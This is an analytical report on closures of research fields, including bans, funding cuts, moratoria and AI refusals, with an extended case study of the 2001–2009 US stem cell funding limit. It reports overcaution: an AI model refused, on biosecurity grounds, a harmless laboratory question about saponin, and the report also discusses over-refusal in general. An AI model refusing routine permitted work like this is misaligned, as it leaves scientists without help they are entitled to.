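# What happens when governments, scientists or AI companies close a field of research

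## What closing a field of research means and how its effects are counted

A closure is any act by a powerful body that stops or sharply limits research on a subject. Governments have closed fields by passing laws, withdrawing money and ordering secrecy. Scientists have agreed to postpone certain experiments, and AI companies now release models that don't answer questions about parts of biology. The stated reason is often safety, but it has also been moral objections or military advantage. A closure's effect on research is hard to establish, because work that stops in one laboratory may start in another and nobody keeps a register of the experiments that scientists considered and then dropped.

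Two closures from 2026 show the range. On 20 July, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. The policy lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, including helping a pathogen to spread, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. It applies where the result could seriously harm society. Two months later, the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open mammalian cells. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that they can read the microbes' DNA. The two report in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5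 refused on biosecurity grounds.

### The instruments and who uses them

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology, published a memorandum called *The Regulatory Environment for Science*. It sorts controls on research by whether they apply to the choice of topic, the conduct of the experiment, or the communication of the result. Most of the examples below come from the memorandum.

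| Instrument | Who uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ban | Legislatures | A 1974 Massachusetts law that made experiments on human fetuses a felony |
| Funding cut | Government agencies and other funders | The US policy of July 2026 |
| Voluntary moratorium | Scientists in the field | Molecular biologists' suspension of some genetic experiments in the 1970s |
| Secrecy order | Governments, especially their military branches | Wartime controls on the US atomic bomb project |
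| Permit rule | Regulators | Federal licences to hold radioactive materials |
| Publication control | Journals, scientific societies, censors | Physics journals' agreement in 1940 to hold back articles that could help someone build an atomic bomb |
| Refusal of a tool | AI companies | Claude Opus 5.5's refusal of the saponin question |

A moratorium is a closure that its makers mean to be temporary, and governments can impose one as well as scientists.

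A legal ban applies to everyone in the territory, while a funding cut applies only to those who take the money. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function work at every US organisation would take a further act of Congress. A funder can still set conditions that cover research it doesn't pay for. Any institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must look for such gain-of-function work on its premises, whoever pays for it, and report it to the government every year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

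Some fields close without anyone deciding to close them. From the mid-1970s, US rules required a national Ethics Advisory Board to review federally funded research on human fetuses. The government let the board lapse in 1980. Because no such project could go ahead without the board's review, this was in effect a ban. In 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that successive health secretaries had left the situation unchanged.

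### Holding, displacement, chill and delay

A closure *holds* when little of the targeted work goes on anywhere while it is in force. A law that stops the work in every laboratory in one country has not held if laboratories in other countries take up the same experiments.

*Displacement* is research that a closure pushes to another place, funder, institution or method, or into secrecy. In 2004 California responded to federal limits on stem cell research by committing $3 billion of its own over ten years. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates the gain at 20 percent more publications than in a comparison state. A scientist whose question is refused by one AI model can take it to another within minutes. In the test on bede.im, four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) answered the question that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused. Quick, an expert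 in the technique, graded their reports between 60 and 85 percent. Claude Opus 5, the older model from the same company, also answered and got 75 percent. The whole test cost $4.59. It used one question and one grader, and it shows that scientists can get a refused question answered elsewhere, but not how many do.

*Chill* is the loss of permitted research because people avoid coming near a rule. Vague wording makes it more likely. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many legal scholars thought the Massachusetts law was imprecise enough to frighten researchers away from lawful work, though this was a legal opinion about what might happen, not a count of abandoned projects. The 2026 policy could have the same effect. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, the definition depends on what experts would expect to happen with "a non-trivial likelihood",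 and failing to recognise and report dangerous work can end a grant. A cautious virologist might well drop a lawful project that comes close to meeting the definition. Over-refusal, in which an AI model refuses a harmless request, also prevents permitted research, but in that case the scientist has asked for help and the restriction has been applied too broadly.

*Delay* is research that happens later than it otherwise would have. Reason (2025) reported that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, suspended funding for 40 experiments in July 2025. A year later, NIH's notice about the new policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept all work labeled "potential" dangerous gain-of-function on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. Some of that work may be permissible, since the policy allows "potential"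 cases to go ahead once an independent panel decides that they fall outside the prohibited category.

Even a temporary interruption in funding can lead laboratory staff to leave the country. Cheng, Perlman and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Funding Delays on the Research Workforce*, linked university payments to US tax records and followed people whose laboratories had a gap in a major NIH grant. In laboratories with few other grants, a gap of more than 30 days made employees 2.5 percentage points more likely to no longer work in the United States. The study examined ordinary funding interruptions, not the closure of a field, and a postdoc who emigrates may also change subject. Even so, the finding makes it plausible that a pause a government regards as temporary will move some people permanently.

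One closure can produce all of these outcomes. Under the 2026 policy, a company with no federal money can legally continue its research. A university group may switch to purely computational work, which the policy does not restrict unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people on a US list of concern. Other groups will wait for the review panel, and some may give up a neighbouring project that nobody meant to stop. A single total for "research lost" would combine effects that have little in common.

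### Why a count of papers is not enough

The easiest method is to count publications before and after the closure. One problem is that research can continue without being published. By the middle of 1940, most physics journals had agreed to delay articles on nuclear fission that might help someone build a bomb. Anyone counting fission papers over the next few years would have seen the subject fade while the United States was putting an enormous effort into it.

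A before-and-after count also lumps together the many reasons a field changes. In the 1980s, US scientists who wanted to study illegal drugs had to register with the Department of Justice, undergo an investigation and obtain the drug from a federal institute. Requests fell, and officials attributed this partly to waning interest. They may have been right, but scientists who had lost interest and scientists deterred by the paperwork would have looked the same in the figures. Telling them apart requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the rules.

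*Difference-in-differences* is the usual way to make such an estimate from historical data, and *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular design of its kind. The method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The best-known example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises, is a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and Card and Krueger used the change in fast-food employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania to estimate how it would have changed in New Jersey without the rise.

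An invented case shows how the arithmetic works for research. A government closes one field and leaves a similar one open.

| | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed field | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Similar open field | 100 | 150 | +50 |

Compared only with its own past, the closed field grew by 20 papers, from 100 to 120. Judging by the open field, it would have grown by 50, to 150, without the closure. The estimated effect of the closure is (120 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −30, a loss of 30 papers.

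The estimate depends on what economists call parallel trends, the assumption that without the closure the two fields would have changed by the same amount. No one can check this directly, because no one can observe how the closed field would have changed had it stayed open. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes two ways the assumption can fail. The groups may already have been on different paths, or something may affect only one of them after the policy begins, such as a discovery that draws many scientists into the open field. The paper proposes making a second estimate from the affected group's own past and checking whether the two agree. If the closed field had been adding 50 papers per period before the closure, its own record also points to 150, and the estimated loss of 30 looks fairly reliable. If it had been adding 20, its record points to 120, which implies no loss.

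Closing a field of research usually affects the comparison field too, which makes the loss harder to estimate. Suppose the closed field produces 120 papers and the open field 150, giving an estimated loss of 30. If 10 of the open field's papers came from scientists who had left the closed one, the open field would have produced only 140 without the closure, so the true loss is 20. Chill causes the opposite error. If nervousness about the rule cost the open field 10 papers, it would otherwise have produced 160, and the true loss is 40. The most similar field is the best comparison in other respects, but it is also the most likely to have both problems.

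The estimated effect of a closure also depends on whether growth is measured in papers or as a percentage. Suppose an open field grows from 200 papers to 300 while the closed field grows from 100 to 120. If the closed field would otherwise have gained 100 papers, as the open field did, it would have reached 200, and the loss is 80 papers. If it would have grown by 50%, the same rate as the open field, it would have reached only 150, and the loss is 30. Careful researchers will state which measure they use and why.

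The total amount of research in a field also doesn't show who is doing it. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) found in *Growing Stem Cells* that after the US limited stem cell funding, elite institutions and scientists with foreign partners drove the American research that continued.

### The displacement rate

Papers missing from one country's count may appear in another's. The *displacement rate* is the share of the work stopped in the closed area that reappears elsewhere because of the closure. If 100 projects stop at home and 40 reappear abroad, the rate is 40 percent and the worldwide total falls by 60 projects.

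A project counts as displaced only if it would not have started without the closure. If foreign laboratories would have started 15 of those 40 projects anyway, the closure displaced only 25, so the rate is 25 percent and the net reduction is 75. Undetected projects make the true rate higher. If the closure also moved 20 projects into a secret programme, on top of the original 40, the rate is 60 percent and the net reduction is 40. A published rate therefore depends heavily on where the researchers looked. In principle it can exceed 100 percent, if a closure provokes a rival government or a private donor into paying for more work than the closure stopped. The rate also counts projects without considering how dangerous each one is, which matters when work moves to a laboratory with weaker safety rules.

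### What each kind of evidence can see

Given assumptions about costs and motives, theory can predict when a ban should hold and when it should mostly move research around, but not how large the effect will be. Statistical studies can measure the effect where a closure left thousands of papers, patents or grants to compare, but they miss work that leaves no public record. Interviews and surveys can reveal what the databases miss, including projects that scientists dropped after reading a new rule. However, they depend on memory and on who chooses to reply, and scientists who resent a rule have reason to emphasize its drawbacks.

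Case histories are the main way to learn about secret programmes, usually decades later, when archives open or participants talk. They probably understate how much research continued in secret, because they leave out the programmes that were never revealed. A single case also has no comparison group, so historians have to argue from motives and timing about what the closure caused.

An AI model's refusals are easy to count, since a tester can put the same questions to every model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 such questions, distinguishes counting refusals from trials that measure whether AI help changes what people manage to do in a laboratory. We cannot learn from a refusal rate whether the person gave up or opened another model. Controlled experiments deal with the counterfactual problem best, because researchers assign the restriction at random. However,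 these experiments have to be small, and no government is going to choose at random which provinces to ban a science in.

None of these methods can count a disaster that a closure prevented. If a field's experiments carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the field has about a 99% chance of staying open for ten years without one. A closure that removed the danger entirely would also produce ten years without a catastrophe, while the drop in research would appear in publication counts within a few years. Any figure for the harm averted therefore has to come from an estimate of the risk.

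## What theory predicts about bans, displacement and lost benefits

Most arguments for closing a field start from the observation that true information can do harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard and distinguishes several types. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The knowledge that a fission bomb is possible is an idea hazard, because even without technical details it may be enough to guide a capable team. Drawing attention to a threat already described in the open literature is an attention hazard, because an attacker with many options to search through gains from knowing which ones experts fear.

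A ban can create an attention hazard, because a government that bans a type of experiment has to describe it, and adversaries can learn from the description where to look. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, as when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He gives reasons to make exceptions to openness, but he doesn't weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so he doesn't show how many exceptions are justified.

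### The case for closure

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

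Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a ban fails, though it is also his clearest example of a discovery worth stopping. Physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The US government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it can't explain why without giving the secret away. Students and professors shut out of their field guess at the reason, and some of them work it out and tell colleagues to show off what they know. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret on principle, government employees let it slip, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

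He argues that halting all research is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe, and that censorship is at best a temporary measure. In his view, only much more intensive surveillance and stronger global governance would give general protection, but he leaves open whether the world should want them. He does defend giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make nuclear power only slightly cheaper but could make bombs easier to build.

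The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that policy built around extreme and very unlikely cases will turn out badly. Past data would be weak evidence about a technology nobody has invented yet, but Hanson's second point applies to any closure justified only by a worst case.

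The more practical form of the argument is *differential technology development*, which means slowing dangerous work and speeding up work that protects against it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) take climate policy as their model in *Differential technology development*, since governments have promoted low-emission technologies to replace polluting ones. The protective work can be a defence, a way of making the risky technology safer, or a substitute for it. The approach requires someone to foresee which technologies are dangerous and to change the order in which they arrive. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), finds both the prediction and the reordering "sometimes viable".

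In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt applies the idea to pandemics. He wants a treaty banning experiments that identify viruses able to cause one, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would use the time gained to build systems that detect new pathogens by sequencing, and to equip essential workers with better respirators. Esvelt expects the treaty to delay proliferation "without slowing beneficial advances". He cites nuclear physics, which has been under security restrictions for decades, while nuclear power avoided 74 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1971 and 2018. The example shows that a restricted field can stay productive, but it doesn't show that no benefits were lost, because there is no unrestricted version of the field to compare it with.

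### The case against legal bans

Marchant and Pope (2009), in *The Problems with Forbidding Science*, doubt that legislators can write a ban that stops dangerous research without also stopping other work. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, members of at least 26 US state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning, using at least 14 different definitions of it. The definition proposed in five states was better suited to plant cuttings than to human cloning. It appeared to make having identical twins a crime, and it did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly.

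Even a well-drafted law can become outdated. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, on the assumption that such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't change the law until 1996. Marchant and Pope expect laws that restrict research to be just as slow to change, even though the facts change faster there. They also expect politicians to pick targets for partisan reasons. Almost everyone in the United States favoured a ban on reproductive cloning, but some supporters held it up because they wanted it to cover cloning for medical research as well.

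Their other objections are that bans are hard to enforce and that the results of research are hard to predict. Scientists can move to a country that permits the work, and inspectors can't easily tell what a private laboratory is doing. In the 1960s few people would have predicted that the study of certain bacterial enzymes would give biologists their basic tool for cutting DNA. A ban may also block the remedy for the danger it addresses, since the biology that could produce a weapon could also produce the vaccine. Marchant and Pope accept that research can have unwelcome results that are just as hard to predict. Dolly's creators wanted sheep that made useful proteins in their milk, but their work also brought human cloning closer.

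They would keep legal bans for the most severe and unavoidable risks, and draw them as narrowly as possible. For most dual-use research (research whose results can be used for good or harm), they prefer professional norms, codes of conduct and limits on publication. A journal can delay a paper, remove the dangerous details or restrict them to qualified readers without stopping the research. They argue that scientists can escape a national law by moving, but will keep a bad reputation wherever they go.

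This argument is persuasive for academic scientists, who depend on the good opinion of their peers, but much less so for a secret military programme or a company that never publishes. Even when publication is limited, the discovery still exists, and so do the people who made it. The badly drafted bills are good evidence that legislators make mistakes, but Marchant and Pope don't estimate how much research such mistakes have prevented.

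### An accounting rule

The two cases differ mostly over quantities. A simple rule, devised for this report, makes the difference easier to see.

Suppose a closure stops R units of risky work. A share D of that work, the displacement rate, reappears elsewhere, where each unit is k times as hazardous. The closure also stops S units of harmless work. Each unit of the targeted work has expected harm h and expected benefit b, and each unit of harmless work has benefit c.

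Without the closure, the expected harm is hR. With it, DR units continue elsewhere at a harm of kh each, which leaves khDR. The closure therefore averts hR(1 − kD). In exchange, the world loses the benefits of the targeted work that no longer happens, bR(1 − D), and of the harmless work, cS. The closure pays if

hR(1 − kD) > bR(1 − D) + cS.

If D = 0.4 and k = 2, only 40 percent of the work has moved, but it is twice as dangerous in its new location, so kD is 0.8 and four fifths of the safety gain is lost. If kD exceeds 1, the closure increases danger. The table shows how large the harm per unit must be, as a multiple of the benefit, before a closure of 100 units does more good than harm. It assumes that harmless and targeted work are equally beneficial (c = b).

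| D | k | Share of safety gain left | Harm needed if no harmless work is lost | Harm needed if 50 harmless units are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 1 × benefit | 1.5 × benefit |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.75 × benefit | 1.4 × benefit |
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 1 × benefit | 1.8 × benefit |
| 0.4 | 2 | 20% | 3 × benefit | 5.5 × benefit |
| 0.6 | 2 | −20% | Never pays | Never pays |

If displaced work is equally hazardous in its new location (k = 1) and no harmless research is lost, displacement makes a closure less effective but doesn't turn a good closure into a bad one, because the benefits move along with the risks. Displacement can make a good closure bad if the work moves to more dangerous places, or if the closure also stops harmless research, because that loss stays the same size while the safety gain shrinks. A government that counts harm everywhere but benefits only at home will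 set a higher bar for closure, since it treats the benefits of work that moves abroad as lost. With D = 0.4, k = 2 and no harmless work lost, it would require the harm to be five times the benefit instead of three times.

The least certain quantity is h. Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science in general is worth the risk that it will help someone engineer a pandemic. In his model, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as new biological dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to annual mortality and can't end civilization. He took his risk estimates from a tournament in which 170 people made and debated forecasts. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions. Both groups' estimates imply added mortality well below 0.15 percent, so the answer depends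 on the risk of extinction. The experts' estimate of that annual risk is 140 times the superforecasters'.

Clancy's figures cover all of science, whose benefits are enormous. Closing off only a few experiments gives up far less and could be worthwhile at a much lower risk. But the 140-fold disagreement about risk is far larger than any difference in the table, so people who agree completely about displacement and lost research can still reach opposite conclusions about a closure.

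### The unilateralist's curse

The rule adds up the harm from each project. This works for laboratory accidents, where twice as many experiments bring roughly twice the danger, but it works poorly for information hazards, because a dangerous method needs to be published only once. The risk then depends on the chance that at least one person publishes it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this chance can be high even if everyone means well. They imagine several people who could each take some step, such as publishing a discovery, and who want to do so only if it would benefit the world. Each makes an independent estimate of its value, and some estimates are too high. If the step is in fact harmful, the person who overestimates it most is the one who takes it. With n independent actors who each proceed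 with probability p, the probability that someone does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of proceeding, the chance that at least one proceeds is 64 percent. Closing half of the laboratories lowers that chance to 40 percent, a reduction of little more than a third. With all 20 still active, each laboratory's own chance would have to fall to about one in 400 to bring the overall chance down to 5 percent. A voluntary moratorium among many laboratories is therefore fragile even when nearly every laboratory respects it.

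The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but scientists often don't, because they read the same journals and ask each other for advice. The chance would be 19 percent if the 20 laboratories belonged to four groups whose members always reached the same decision, and 5 percent if all 20 always agreed. Fear of a rival can instead increase the chance by raising everyone's p at once. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. write that this set off the British bomb project.

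People who know about the curse can also correct for it. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her estimate, because winning suggests that she has overestimated the value. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues advise a scientist to ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided against publishing. They also recommend sharing evidence, voting, or deferring to an institution, and cite the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as a case where scientists waited for a joint decision.

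Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that ordinary institutions often guard against the curse already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the problem. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives experiments on flu viruses as an example. Governments are most likely to consider closures in these areas.

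The same arithmetic applies to people who can block research. If a harmless project needs approval from 20 bodies, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the project fails 64 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse. They also concede that the historical record may not support conformity, since mavericks made many advances that their contemporaries would have stopped. But they answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that some recklessness helped. Adding gatekeepers therefore makes wrongful refusals more common and reckless approvals rarer.

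### The value of delay

A closure that only delays dangerous research, because the work moves elsewhere, can still be worthwhile if people use the delay to prepare. Suppose a dangerous technique would arrive in year 5 and a good defence against it in year 10. If the technique carries a 2 percent chance of disaster in each year without a defence, the total risk over those five years is 9.6 percent. A closure that delays the technique until year 8 leaves two exposed years and a risk of 4 percent. The delay removes more than half of the risk, even though all of the research eventually takes place. The accounting rule has to be applied to a stated period, because measured in year 20 the displacement rate would be 100 percent and, with k = 1, the rule would show no safety gain.

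The benefit disappears if the closure slows the defence as well. If the defence arrives in year 13 instead of year 10, the world is again exposed for five years and the risk returns to 9.6 percent, only later. Marchant and Pope's warning that a ban may block the remedy for the danger it targets matters most in this case. Esvelt's proposals largely avoid the problem, because respirators and routine sequencing of samples don't require anyone to find out which viruses could start a pandemic, though a vaccine against a particular engineered virus might. Bostrom adds that delay offers no lasting solution if the defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

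How long a closure must last depends on how fast techniques spread. According to Esvelt, a typical advance from a leading biology laboratory has taken one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high school students. This gives governments some time to prepare before a technique is widely accessible. However, these estimates date from 2022, and Clancy expects AI to lower the skill barrier, so techniques may already spread faster.

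Delaying research may also increase the total risk. Clancy describes a 2020 growth model by Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth raises the risk in each year but may shorten the dangerous period enough to reduce the total risk. This is an argument against slowing science in general, but it is weaker against closing a narrow field, which hardly affects how rich a society becomes.

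### Will everything that can be invented be invented?

People on both sides of the debate appeal to inevitability. Opponents of a closure say that someone will make the discovery anyway. Supporters say that once a destructive technology exists, someone will use it, so scientists should not create it. The claim that whatever can be invented will be invented is impossible to refute unless it comes with a date, because its defenders can always say that a missing invention is just late.

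The record is mixed on how long discoveries and their use can be held back. Rotblat correctly assumed in 1939 that other physicists were doing the same experiments. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States first used one, and Bostrom writes that without spies it would have needed only another year or two. Discoveries close to the frontier of research seem hard to hold back for long. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is thought to have had one. The basic physics is public, but enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and governments guard them closely. This suggests that states can limit who builds a known technology, which is easier than preventing its discovery. The record is also biased towards failed suppression, because a perfectly suppressed discovery would not appear in it.

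In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote, in a passage that Clancy quotes, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" in technology, and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. A five-year delay could be very valuable if a defence is four years away, but nearly worthless if it is thirty years away. Bostrom makes a related point about the scientist who says that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. If his work made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of effort, but if it brings the discovery forward by even a month, that month may carry a risk.

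In theory, displacement (D) should be low when the work needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium, and high when it needs only a published sequence and an ordinary laboratory. The relative danger of displaced work (k) should be above 1 when projects move to places with weaker safety rules, and below 1 when they move into secure government facilities. The loss of harmless work (S) should grow with the vagueness of the rule and the severity of the penalty. But theory can't give the sizes of D, k and S, and modest differences in them can determine whether a closure is worthwhile. If D is 0.4 and no harmless work is lost, closing research whose expected harm is twice its benefit is worthwhile if the displaced work is as safe as before, but makes things worse if that work is twice as dangerous.

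## The US limit on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009: publication studies

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could legally continue the work with other money and kept publishing, so researchers can use their publications to look for lost and displaced work. Estimates of the loss in American research range from more than half in the worst years to no significant loss overall.

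### What the rule allowed

Stem cells can renew themselves and turn into specialised cells. An adult stem cell from blood mostly yields blood cells, whereas an embryonic stem cell can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. This makes embryonic cells useful for studying early development and a possible source of replacement tissue. Scientists obtain them by removing the inner cells of an embryo a few days old, which destroys the embryo. The cells can then multiply in the laboratory for years as a *cell line*, which many teams can use without destroying another embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin reported the first human lines in 1998. The company Geron paid for the work because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

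According to NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), Bush's rule allowed federal funding for work on a stem cell line only if scientists had begun deriving it before 9 p.m. on 9 August 2001. The embryo had to be left over from an attempt to have a child, and its donors had to have given informed consent without any financial inducement. Federal money could not pay for deriving or studying newer lines, but private, state and local money could.

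Bush said more than 60 stem cell lines would be available, but a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing doubted that many would be usable. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a later count in which 21 of 78 approved lines qualified for research and scientists actively used only four.

Universities also had to keep federal money away from the newer lines. Furman and colleagues write that scientists working on both kinds of line needed physically separate laboratories. But Brickley (2002), in *US stem cell rules clarified*, reported that in March 2002 NIH had said simple bookkeeping would be enough. Some universities may therefore have spent more on compliance than the rule required.

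Whether Bush's rule counts as a closure depends on what it is compared with. The Clinton administration had invited proposals for embryonic stem cell research but never made a grant, so the rule allowed the first federal funding for it, which came to about $24 million in 2005. But in 2000 scientists had expected more generous terms, and their colleagues in Britain, Israel and Singapore faced fewer limits. The studies below measure the rule against that expectation, using other fields and other countries to estimate what Americans would otherwise have published.

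The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13505* (2009) ended the limit on 9 March 2009. Federal money still can't pay for deriving lines from embryos.

### Evidence of a temporary loss

Furman and colleagues counted, by year and country, the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the rule. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a process in which short pieces of RNA switch off particular genes, as a comparison. Both fields took off in 1998 after discoveries in the United States. Scientists moving from one field to the other would have distorted the comparison, but this was unlikely because the fields' techniques differ so much.

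The method is a difference-in-differences with an extra step. It measures how American citations to the stem cell papers changed relative to foreign ones, then subtracts the corresponding change for RNA interference papers. The subtraction is needed because science was spreading to other countries anyway, and the American share of both fields might have fallen even without the funding limit.

By this measure, American research on embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after 2001. The gap was widest in 2003, at 60 percent. By 2007 it had narrowed to an estimated 21 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups: papers that appeared next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and papers on adult and animal stem cells.

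| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

All three comparisons show a clear drop in 2002 and 2003. They disagree about whether it lasted.

Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem cell research because American scientists could easily have switched to adult or animal cells. But such switching would make the loss look larger, and this comparison gives the smallest loss. If the rule also hurt American work on other stem cells, since many laboratories used both kinds, the last row of the table understates the damage. The United States may also have been losing ground in stem cell research for unrelated reasons, in which case the first row overstates the damage.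 The citation counts don't show which of these explanations is right.

The rule also can't explain most of the drop in 2001, because papers published that year mostly reported experiments begun before August. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the grant proposals that NIH had invited. This is plausible, and it would mean that the threat of a closure can reduce research before the closure begins. However, their estimate for 1999 is already 36 percent below the expected level, though only weakly significant, so some of the early decline may be noise or an existing trend.

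### Evidence of no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers instead of citations. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and compared their authors' countries with those of authors in other stem cell research and in RNA interference research. They classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as "constrained" and 34 others, including Britain, China and Israel, as "flexible".

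| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The United States produced as large a share of embryonic stem cell papers as of RNA interference papers, and a larger share than of other stem cell papers. Vakili and colleagues give 31 percent in their text for other stem cell research, but that figure includes papers from 1980 onward, so the table uses the matching years instead. They conclude that the funding limit had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, although they see a lag in the early 2000s.

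The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, partly because they cover different periods. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 embryonic stem cell papers from the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 percent of their total. If American scientists had written none of them, the American share for the whole period would have fallen by two percentage points at most. In a field growing this fast, most of a decade's papers come from its last few years, so a delay at the beginning would barely change the total. The total also includes papers from 2009 and 2010, after the repeal.

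The studies also measure different things. A paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using human embryonic cells. Peter Löser and colleagues, whose argument Moon and Cho summarise, found that American performance seems to decline if the field is defined as papers citing Thomson, but holds up if it is defined as papers that derive or use the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, a later study by Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), again found that the American contribution had stayed high throughout the decade. Furman and colleagues' citation data also miss any new line of research that doesn't build on the early papers.

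Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from the choice of comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compare against other stem cell research, they find no loss for 2004 to 2007, which is close to Vakili and colleagues' result. The safest reading is that the rule and the uncertainty before it held back American research for about three years. The research had mostly recovered by 2007, and whether it had fully recovered depends on the comparison field.

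### The work the rule targeted

The rule restricted deriving new stem cell lines much more than studying old ones, so Moon and Cho separated the two. They identified 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 and sorted them into papers on deriving lines, on turning the cells into specialised types (differentiation), and on medical uses.

| US share of papers | 1998–2001 | 2002–05 | 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
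| Deriving lines | 25% | 14% | 27% |
| Differentiation | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| All embryonic stem cell research | 22% | 30% | 31% |

The American share of derivation papers nearly halved after the rule and then recovered, while its share of differentiation papers rose. One would expect this pattern if scientists kept to the permitted work. It also suggests that the rule did little to discourage differentiation research, although scientists who wanted to use newer cell lines for it still needed non-federal funding.

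These derivation figures rest on very few papers, however. The 25 percent before the rule comes from two American papers. The 14 percent for 2002 to 2005 comes from five, and one more would have raised it to 16 percent. Moon and Cho find that the American share of derivation papers in 2002 to 2005 was significantly below the American share of the whole field, which supports their conclusion but gives little indication of the size of the loss. Derivation also accounted for less than 10 percent of papers in the field, so even a severe loss there would hardly change a total like Vakili and colleagues'.

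### Where the research went

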